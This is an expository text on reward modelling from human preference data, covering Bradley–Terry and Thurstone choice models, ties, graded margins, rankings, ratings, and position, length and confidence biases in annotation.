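Real preference datasets rarely contain the repeated choices that these calculations need. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that annotators typically compare each response only once, with one other response. A dataset with 10,000 responses would contain 5,000 comparisons. In a public arena where users rate whole chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average.

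If a reward model had to learn a separate score for each response, a single comparison would not be enough. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one from the other group. Two responses that are compared once, and never with any other response, fail this condition, so the winner's best-fitting score would be infinitely far above the loser's.

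Reward models avoid this by scoring responses on features that many responses share. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which one response includes a worked example and the other doesn't, and the response with the example wins 75 times. A reward model that uses only this feature will score the response with the example 1.10 higher, the same lead as if one annotator had judged a single pair 100 times and chosen that response 75 times.

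That 75% could arise in different ways. Annotators might be unsure about every pair, in which case 1.10 describes each one fairly well. Or they might be sure about every pair, because 75 of the prompts clearly call for an example and 25 clearly don't. Then 1.10 describes none of the pairs, and a reward model that better distinguished the two kinds of prompt would learn a large lead for the response with an example on the 75 prompts and for the other response on the 25.

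The figure could also arise because three-quarters of annotators always prefer examples. In Sun and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator chooses consistently, and the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. In Thurstone's basic case, the randomness is within a single observer. Both can produce the same curve, so the gap between a reward model's scores may reflect hesitation within annotators, disagreement between them, or both.

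Kaufmann and colleagues write that standard RLHF can learn the strength of preferences only by generalising between comparisons. Their method adds indirect evidence of strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, and compares these signals only within similar groups, such as one person's answers. In experiments with simulated choices and response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. Text length and distractions also affect real response times, so the saving with human annotators could be smaller.

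### How many bits are in a choice?

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a forced choice can reveal. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so a single choice between A and B carries at most one bit. Noise reduces this. If the flip rate is e, meaning that the annotator departs from her usual answer with probability e, her choice carries at most 1 − H(e) bits about what that usual answer is. H is the binary entropy function, which measures the uncertainty about whether a given answer is a flip:

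H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At a flip rate of 0.1, H is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. The loss is steep because a reader of the dataset doesn't know which tenth of the answers are flips. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, each flip rate also corresponds to a gap between the scores:

| Flip rate | Score gap | Most a choice can say about the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.71 bits |
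| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

If every comparison had a flip rate of 0.1, 50,000 comparisons would carry at most about 26,500 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of roughly 550 words.

Even this limit assumes that both answers seemed equally likely to win beforehand. Annotators choose reliably on the easiest pairs, but those choices add little information because the developer could mostly predict them. If a reward model could already predict with 99% confidence that A would win, even a perfectly consistent annotator's choice would add only about 0.08 bits on average.

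Estimating the size of a gap is a different problem, and close pairs are more informative for it. One comparison gives about 25 times as much information about the size of the gap when the true probability is 50% as when it is 99%. A precise estimate still takes many comparisons. If an annotator picks A in 75 out of 100 independent repeats, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.65 to 1.55.

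A large dataset can make up for a lot of noise, at least when the noise has the expected form. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew simulated choices from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless labels. If every label had the same 33.6% chance of being wrong, each would carry at most 0.08 bits of information. The true average is somewhat higher because Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on close pairs. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels still appeared, though with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. But the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the result is not evidence that training copes equally well with the mistakes people make.

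### Does noise depend only on the gap?

According to the Bradley–Terry model, two pairs with the same score gap produce the same amount of inconsistency, whatever the responses are like. Thurstone's law is more general. In modern notation, it says:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. S_A and S_B are the average impressions the two items make, σ_A and σ_B measure how much those impressions fluctuate, and ρ is the correlation between the fluctuations. This correlation can be positive if a generous mood improves the observer's impression of both items, or negative if an unusually good impression of one makes the other look worse.

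In Thurstone's simplest case, the fluctuations all have the same spread and are uncorrelated, so only the gap matters. His model then differs from Bradley–Terry only in the shape of the curve, and only slightly. In the example with two 75% results, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 90%. Telling these apart would take thousands of repeats, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

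Unequal fluctuations cause much more trouble. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagines judges comparing three handwriting samples. Two are equally good on average, but one of them is easy to evaluate and opinions of the other vary widely. The judges split 50–50 between these two. Against the third, which is clearly worse, the easy one wins perhaps 90% or 95% of the time and the ambiguous one only 70% or 80%. Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce this pattern, because a 50–50 split means the two samples have equal scores, and samples with equal scores must win equally often against the third.

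Thurstone also shows that the same percentage can reflect different gaps between samples. In another example, judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the second gap is 50% larger because the samples get progressively harder to judge. He thought it was safe to assume that metal weights that look alike are equally hard to judge, but that this was unlikely to be true of pieces of English writing. Chatbot responses seem at least as varied, since some contain dates that are either right or wrong and others contain jokes that an annotator may enjoy one day and find irritating the next.

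Some errors may also have nothing to do with the responses, hence the assumption by Christiano and colleagues that one answer in ten is random. Half of those answers would be right anyway, so even with an enormous gap the annotator picks the worse option 5% of the time:

P(A chosen over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For the running example, this version predicts 88%, again close to the original 90%. The floor has a bigger effect on training when a record is surprising. Suppose the reward model puts one response 6 points ahead, but the record shows the annotator picked the other. Under the plain Bradley–Terry loss, this record pulls the scores together about as strongly as any record can. With the 5% floor, the pull is more than 20 times weaker, because the floor allows for a slip of the finger. If the reward model was wrong and the annotator had noticed something important, the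 floor also slows the correction.

Developers could test for a floor on the error rate with little effort by including pairs with an obvious winner. Under Bradley–Terry, the error rate should approach zero as the gap between the two scores grows. If it levels off at a few per cent, a model that includes some constant rate of error fits better.

Whitfill and Slocum claim to have evidence against the logistic curve. For more than 25,000 pairs, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The distribution of amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But that distribution describes how preference strength varies across pairs, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve describes repeated choices about a single pair. Those choices could follow the curve exactly with almost any distribution of score gaps in the dataset.

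Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, consider an annotator who has an implicit probability distribution over responses and chooses between any two in proportion to their probabilities. They show that, given enough comparisons, the best-fitting reward model recovers the logarithm of that distribution, up to a constant. With 32,768 simulated comparisons, a small neural network reproduced a two-peaked distribution quite closely. But when the annotator follows a different rule from the one the reward model assumes, training can produce a badly tuned language model. Dumoulin and colleagues treat the choice of rule as an empirical question, and datasets with one judgement per pair are poorly suited to answering it.

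### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this doesn't matter when developers use a reward model to find good responses, because the model only has to rank them correctly. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as doubling or cubing every score, leaves the best response first. It may make the choice probabilities wrong, but ranking doesn't require them. On this view, it is enough to assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the true gap is larger, without specifying a curve.

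They therefore tried a simpler method. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict from one response alone whether it had won its comparison, rather than which of two responses wins. The classifier's confidence, before conversion to a probability, serves as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry reward models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

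The annotators in these experiments were existing reward models with artificial noise, and the noise followed a logistic curve that depended only on the score gap. Bradley–Terry did worse than the classifiers in many runs even though its assumption about noise was correct. This makes the classifiers' success more impressive, but we can infer little from it about people whose errors depend on ambiguity or inattention.

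The test Sun and colleagues used also suited the argument, because it depended only on the order of the scores. They had a language model write 500 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best, so badly distorted gaps between the scores would not have affected the result.

In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order, because training maximises the average score. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2. A language model that always writes the middle one averages 1, and so does one that alternates between the best and the worst. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but alternating averages 5, so training will favour it. The penalty for moving away from the earlier model also makes the size of the gaps matter, as the effect of halving them showed.

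The same problem arises between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum compare two models on three prompts. The first model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, while the second has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. The second model wins by two choices to one, although most people would want the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on such choices can always identify the model a developer would prefer overall. They also tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher than it started on 27% of them, even though the overall loss fell. So training does sacrifice some prompts for others, and we can't tell from the choices alone which sacrifices are worthwhile.

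One proposed remedy is to train on the amounts annotators say they would pay. On held-out pairs, a model trained this way predicted those amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than one trained on choices alone. Some improvement was to be expected, since the model had been trained on the same kind of answer it was tested on. The result does show that the stated amounts contain a learnable pattern beyond what the choices contain, but the annotators never had to spend the money.

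## Which answers the annotator may give: choices, ties, scales, rankings, ratings and reasons

Asking annotators what they would pay for a better response is an unusual way to learn more than which one won. Developers more often change the list of answers. Suppose an annotator likes both explanations of "per capita" and leans slightly towards A. Depending on the format, she might answer:

| Format | Her answer | Upper limit on information |
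|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | 1 bit |
| Choice with a tie | Tie | 1.6 bits |
| Choice with four grades of strength | A is slightly better | 3 bits |
| Ranking, with two more responses C and D | A, B, D, C | 4.6 bits |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 6 for A and 6 for B | 5.6 bits |
| Choice with a reason | A, because it includes a calculation | Depends on the list of reasons |

The most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. There are 2 possible answers for a forced choice and 49 for a pair of ratings. Answers carry less information when they are noisy or predictable, or when annotators neglect some of the options. Developers also often collect more detail than their training method can use.

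### Two buttons or three

When the annotator has only two buttons, one for each response, every pair she reads becomes a training example, even if she has no preference. The developer stores a winner and trains on it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, show what this can look like in UltraFeedback, a public dataset judged by GPT-4. Two responses describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the version of the dataset with "chosen" and "rejected" fields still lists one as the winner.

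If the interface also offers a tie, the simplest way for the developer to handle those answers is to throw them away. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, let crowdworkers answer "equal". After they combined three people's answers for each of 500 pairs, 30.9% of the pairs came out equal. A developer who dropped those pairs would waste almost a third of the comparisons they had paid for.

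Another policy is to build ties into the model. Roger Davidson published an extension of Bradley–Terry in 1970 that does this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write it in this form:

P(A chosen) = exp(r_A) / D

P(tie) = 2ν exp((r_A + r_B)/2) / D

D = exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + 2ν exp((r_A + r_B)/2)

The new number, ν, measures how readily the annotator calls a tie. Some writers define ν to include the 2. If ν is 0, she never calls a tie, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If ν is 1, she calls a tie half the time when the scores are equal. With ν still at 1, if A's score is 2.20 higher than B's, she picks A 56% of the time, calls a tie 38% of the time and picks B 6% of the time.

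Davidson derived the formula from two requirements. When the annotator names a winner, the odds of A against B should be the same as in Bradley–Terry. The probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which makes ties rare when one response is much better.

Rao and Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967. They assumed that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α and so calls a tie. The probability of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − α))), which is the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by α.

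The choice between these methods can matter a good deal. Suppose an annotator judges one pair 160 times, with the repeats disguised, and picks A 90 times, B 10 times and a tie 60 times. The estimated gap depends on how the developer treats the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Estimated lead for A |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.20 |
| Count each as half a win for both | 1.10 |
| Davidson's model, with ν = 1 | 2.20 |
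| Rao and Kupper's model, with α = 1.23 | 1.48 |

Counting each tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, halves the gap in this example. Dropping the ties gives the same gap as Davidson's model, because his first requirement leaves the odds among the remaining answers unchanged. Dropping ties therefore loses information without distorting the gaps if Davidson is right, but makes the gaps too large if Rao and Kupper are right. Both models reproduce these 160 answers exactly, so choosing between them would take repeated judgements of other pairs.

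Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, although the dataset still labelled one of those two the winner.

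Adding the tied pairs made models trained with ordinary DPO worse, but not models trained with either of the new versions. The new models trained with ties performed about as well as models trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original model. They were also better at recognising ties. In one test on new translations, the Rao–Kupper version trained with ties recognised 72% of the tied pairs, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs. It was less accurate on the clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87%.

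No annotator marked a tie in these experiments, and a reader may find two translations very different even when their automatic scores are nearly equal. Guo and colleagues, who also adapted Rao and Kupper's model to DPO, ran one test on votes by people who had compared chatbots online. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, their method predicted 78.5% of the test preferences correctly, against 76.3% for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO reached 77.5% when the ties were left out of training, about one percentage point below their method.

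People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings. At least one never called a tie, and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. Using a single ν for everyone would lead to misreading these answers. If an annotator almost never calls ties, a tie is good evidence that the two items are close. If an annotator often calls them, a win is good evidence that the items differ by more than a little.

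Zhao and colleagues found that experts with higher tie rates agreed less with the group's consensus, and they suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But an expert who sees no difference and reports a tie will also match a consensus ranking less often than one who guesses well.

A tie also differs from a skip. An annotator who answers "equal" reports that the gap between the responses is small, while one who answers "can't tell" may not have understood them. Christiano and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. It is harder to say whether either answer means that the annotator has no preference.

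### How much better?

A graded scale asks for the winner and the size of the win. Anthropic's annotators had such a scale, but Bai and colleagues used it only to remove the weakest preferences. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), who built Llama 2 at Meta, used it in training as well. Their annotators picked a response and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The researchers added a margin, m, to the loss:

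loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the last grade. Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen response 1.10 higher than the other. With no margin, training on this record pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.25, where 1 is the maximum. The strength rises to 0.48 with a margin of 1 and 0.87 with a margin of 3. A "significantly better" record therefore keeps widening the gap long after a record with no margin would have little effect.

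The same idea works without a separate reward model. Guo and colleagues describe a version of DPO that subtracts a margin based on the difference between the two responses' quality scores. Chen and colleagues note that Rao and Kupper's threshold appears in the same place in the formula. Under Rao and Kupper's model, choosing a winner is stronger evidence of a gap in quality when the annotator could have chosen a tie.

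Grades can help with the problem Whitfill and Slocum raised, that an obvious but trivial improvement looks as large as an important one. An annotator can be certain that a response without a spelling mistake is better and still call it only slightly better. But Llama 2's lowest grade covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure". An annotator might choose it because she has judged the difference to be small, or because she can't assess a difference that might be large, such as a disagreement about a drug dose.

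The developer also chose the margins, without asking annotators whether "significantly better" meant three times as much as "slightly better", or whether they all applied the grades by the same standard. For a later model, Llama 3, Meta's researchers went back to using the grades as a filter. According to Chen and colleagues, they kept the pairs marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar responses. This avoids relying on "slightly better" answers, which an annotator may not repeat, but it means paying for judgements that are not used in training.

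### Ranking several responses

Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise results, but they depend on one another. If A is above B and B is above D, then A must be above D.

Four responses form six pairs, and six independent choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. But four responses can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. The other 40 patterns all contain cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which an annotator can't report in a ranking even if she has those preferences. A ranking of nine responses covers 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits, or roughly half a bit per pair.

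Ranking is still an efficient use of reading time. If an annotator reads four responses as two separate pairs, she provides at most 2 bits, less than half of what she could provide by ranking all four. Picking only the best of four, as Ziegler and colleagues asked their annotators to do, also provides at most 2 bits.

The extra bits take effort. Whatever method she uses, putting four responses in order can require at least five comparisons in her head, and nine can require at least 19. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If she misses a false claim in D and ranks D first instead of last, three of the six pairs are wrong. Separate comparisons on different days would give her three chances to notice the false claim.

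Because pairs from the same ranking depend on one another, the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples. After a single pass through the data, it had learned quirks of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They therefore put all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step and averaged the loss over them. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine, with its 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

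A model called Plackett–Luce treats the ranking as one answer. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(A, B, D, C) = [e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))] × [e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))] × [e^(r_D) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))]

If all four scores are equal, this gives every ranking a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. Multiplying six Bradley–Terry probabilities would give 1/64, because that method also assigns probability to the 40 patterns of choices that no ranking can produce.

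### Rating one response at a time

Annotators can rate a response with a number, without seeing another response. Bansal and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7. To train a reward model on the ratings, they rescaled each one to lie between 0 and 1, so that 4 became 0.5, and minimised the squared difference between the rescaled rating and the model's prediction. This treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, even if the annotators didn't intend that.

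Ratings let an annotator report that two attempts are both bad, which a comparison does not allow, as White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Anthropic's red-teaming annotators often had to choose between two bad responses after a few turns of a harmful conversation. Ratings also use the same scale for every prompt, so a developer can at least try to compare a 7 on one prompt with a 3 on another.

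However, people use the scale differently. Zhao and colleagues had the same 15 experts rate paintings from 1 to 5, after showing them reference paintings for each level. One expert's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts worked in three groups that saw different paintings, which may explain some of the difference in averages, but such a wide range in the share of extreme scores is hard to explain that way.

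White and colleagues offer one remedy. In their method, the probability that a person puts a video clip in class i is proportional to

exp(−k (R − b_i)(R − b_{i+1}))

Here R is the model's score for the clip, rescaled to between 0 and 1, b_i and b_{i+1} are the lower and upper limits of the class, and k reflects how consistent the ratings are. When R lies between the limits, the product of the two brackets is negative, so the expression is large. The method sets the limits to match each person's habits. If someone calls 80% of clips good, the lower limit of "good" falls about a fifth of the way up the clips ranked by score. This corrects for leniency, but it would also hide that someone had seen unusually good clips.

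There may also be no single right rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study tasks in which people must pick one rating even though several are defensible. Two annotators might both consider 5 and 6 reasonable for the first "per capita" response. If one writes 5 and the other 6, they appear to disagree, although they hold the same view. The researchers suggest asking annotators for every rating they consider reasonable.

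They tested this by choosing an AI judge to replace human raters. Across 11 rating tasks, the judge that best matched people's forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than a judge chosen using the fuller answers. The test covered AI judges rather than reward models, but annotators resolve the same uncertainty whenever they give a response a single number or choose between two responses.

### When choosing and rating disagree

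Changing the answer format can change how people rank the options, as well as how much detail they give. If people simply reported fixed preferences, only the detail would change. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) showed this change in ranking in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Their participants chose between pairs of bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other might offer a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

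Many people chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose give more weight to the chance of winning.

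Something similar could happen with chatbot responses. An annotator who sees only the Latin explanation of "per capita" may give it a 7 because she can't think of anything wrong with it. When she sees it next to the other response, she notices that it lacks a calculation.

Bansal and colleagues looked for such conflicts in 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. Four crowdworkers compared each pair and four others rated each response alone. The researchers combined three people's answers in each format and turned the ratings into a winner or a tie. They report that the formats were inconsistent for 59.4% of the pairs, but this includes many mild differences:

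| Result of comparing and rating | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Winner in one, equal in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats produced opposite winners for only about one pair in seven. Most of the inconsistency comes from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. Such ties are common when raters give similar scores to most responses. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

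Different people worked in each format, so the differences between formats also include ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, giving half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%, so agreement between the formats was about as high as agreement within one of them. If format made no difference, agreement between the formats should have been somewhat higher, because that comparison combines three people's answers on each side, which removes some noise. The results are consistent with a real effect of format, but they can't show that 59.4% of judgements change when the same person switches from rating to choosing.

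The evaluation format also affected whether comparisons or ratings seemed to be the better training data. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, all supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against those from a reference model. When they compared responses directly, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings by 5.3. When they rated responses separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points.

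Zhao and colleagues gave both tasks to the same experts, so that they were not comparing different people. Each group of five experts rated 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities. To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs. All five experts gave the same answer in 42.4% of direct comparisons and 28.7% of those derived from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings.

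The experts agreed with one another more when they compared paintings, and the increase was usually larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Part of the increase could come from the order of the tasks, because the experts knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Greater agreement also doesn't show that comparisons are closer to what each expert thinks, since putting two paintings side by side may draw everyone's attention to the same obvious difference.

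### Marking passages and giving reasons

The direct way to find out why an annotator chose a response is to ask. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare a simulated robot's routes and tick reasons such as "shorter path" or "safe clearance". Their model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal features:

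loss = choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + a small penalty for large or jumpy rewards

Training on the reasons should push the model towards features people say they care about. With rewards learned from 350 comparisons, the robot reached its goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% when it learned from the task's built-in reward alone. Because the learned rewards drew on both the choices and the reasons, this improvement doesn't show that the reasons helped.

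Annotators can also mark what is wrong with a response and leave a language model to fix it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators read two long responses based on a source document, highlight passages they liked or disliked, tick reasons from a list and pick the better response. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each training pair used one version as the "rejected" response and the next version as the "chosen" one. This produced 1,303 training pairs from 277 responses.

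In a test on 40 new prompts, human judges' choices gave the model trained on these pairs an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on the plain choices. Under the usual Elo formula, the first model would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. An automatic judge found a similar advantage on a larger set of prompts.

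The annotator said that a passage was bad, and the developer assumed that the rewrite was better, so nobody actually chose the responses labelled "chosen" in these pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-revised response might be worse than the original because its parts no longer match in style or aim. Training on small edits with ordinary DPO can also go badly wrong, so they used a different loss.

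Annotators agreed moderately on the winner, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, but their agreement on the exact passages to mark and the reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that annotators weren't trying to mark every fault and would probably endorse many of one another's marks. That is plausible, and easy to check by showing one annotator's marks to another.

Experts may prefer to improve an answer themselves. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, asked 21 professional designers at a technology company to judge web pages written by a language model. Some tasks asked for a choice between two pages, and others let the designers write comments, sketch on the page or edit it directly. The researchers paired the original pages with the improved versions for training. Sketches and edits produced better models than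 plain choices, and people agreed more often about the resulting pairs.

That higher agreement is partly expected, because a designer edits a page to make it better, while two pages from the same model may be flawed in different ways. The designers therefore created clearer pairs, which helps training but doesn't show that they judged more consistently. Editing also lets a designer supply a page that the model would never have generated.

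### What the extra answers cost

Published timings seem to conflict on how much the form of the answer affects annotators' speed. White and colleagues asked 20 people to teach simulated robots using clips one or two seconds long, with half an hour for each format. The participants averaged 14.03 ratings of "good" or "bad" a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took 62% longer. CH-Wang and colleagues found that asking for much more than a choice hardly slowed people down. Their full procedure, including the choice, took 455 seconds per pair of long responses, against 419 seconds for the choice alone.

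These results don't conflict, because the researchers changed different parts of the task. An annotator needs time to take in the material and time to answer. A person who rates a robot sees one clip, while a person who compares sees two and has to remember or contrast them. People who compared got through 17.4 clips a minute, and people who rated got through 14.0. With the long responses, annotators had to read the same question, document and two responses in both formats. Reading and thinking took about seven minutes, so giving the extra answers added only 9% to the time.

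Even so, 36 extra seconds is surprisingly little. On average, annotators highlighted about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair. They can hardly have done all this in 36 seconds, so marking faults probably replaced some of the thinking they would have done before choosing. If so, the time it adds depends on how hard the choice is. Someone can compare two short definitions of "per capita" in ten seconds, and ticking reasons could easily double that.

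The total time also depends on how many judgements a format requires. Zhao and colleagues needed about 7 expert-hours for ratings and 108 for comparisons, although a rating took roughly 6.7 seconds and a comparison only 8.5. Rating 50 paintings takes just 50 judgements per quality from each expert, whereas they collected 612 comparisons. Some of that time might have been better spent on more raters. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings reached 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, and took about 1.4 hours in total instead of 7.2.

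## The screen, the time allowed and what the annotator can check

The time an annotator spends on a pair affects her choice as well as its cost. The layout of the screen also affects her choice. If the interface had swapped the positions of the two explanations of "per capita", she might have chosen the other explanation. A longer or more confident answer might also have persuaded her, especially if she had no time to check it.

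### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Participants explained their choices by describing differences they thought they had noticed, and nobody mentioned position. Asking annotators for their reasons probably wouldn't reveal a position effect either, since people readily explain even choices they didn't make.

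On the Bradley–Terry scale, odds of almost four to one correspond to a gap of just under 1.39, compared with 1.10 for a 75% preference. But the stockings were identical, so no difference in quality could outweigh position. Someone comparing a correct answer with a wrong one has a much better reason to choose. The experiment shows that position can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for chatbot responses.

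The usual remedy is to put the responses in random order. Suppose an annotator would pick A 75% of the time if position had no effect, but something about the layout adds a fixed amount to the score of whichever response is on the right:

| Pull towards the right | Picks A when it is on the right | Picks A when it is on the left | Average | Gap estimated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 1.10 |
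| 0.5 | 83% | 65% | 74% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 96% | 29% | 62% | 0.50 |

Random order stops position from favouring either response overall. Annotators still make some choices based on position, though, which makes the data noisier and shrinks the estimated gap, by more than half in the last row.

A developer who records which side each response was on can estimate the pull toward one side and subtract it. If the order is random, each side should win half the time, and any excess is due to the pull. In the last row, the log-odds of picking A are 3.1 when A is on one side and −0.9 when it is on the other, and their average is the original 1.10. The developer can't make this correction if the record has only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

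### Length and formatting

A developer can't randomise length in the same way, because it is part of the response. An annotator may pick a longer response because it contains more of what she wanted, or because it looks thorough.

One correction adds length to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ(L_A − L_B))))

L is the length of a response in hundreds of words, and γ measures how much annotators favour each extra hundred words. Suppose A wins 75% of the time and is 200 words longer than B, and γ is 0.4. Length then accounts for 0.80 of the 1.10 gap in log-odds. The remaining 0.30 means A would win about 57% of the time against an equally long B. The same method works for headings, bullet points and bold type, with a separate coefficient for each.

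The correction works well only if length is unrelated to quality. If A's extra 200 words contain the worked calculation that annotators wanted, the developer penalises A for being useful. γ is also an average over all prompts, although people usually want more length in a detailed plan than in a definition. The method also can't correct for features that nobody has thought to measure.

Another option is to compare only responses of similar length. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this when they tested a new interface in *DxHF*, leaving out pairs that differed by more than 30 words. This is sensible in an experiment that is not about length, but training data collected this way would give the reward model little evidence about when a longer answer is worth reading.

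Some of a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher may not come from annotators. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the records. The correlation between score and response length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 (on a slightly different measure) with half the labels swapped. Swapping half the labels makes them random, so the tendency must have another source, perhaps the language model that the reward model started from. A reward model could therefore favor longer responses even if its annotators didn't care about length.

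### Confident answers

A researcher can find out whether people are reacting to style or content by varying the style and checking the content separately. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, giving several language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

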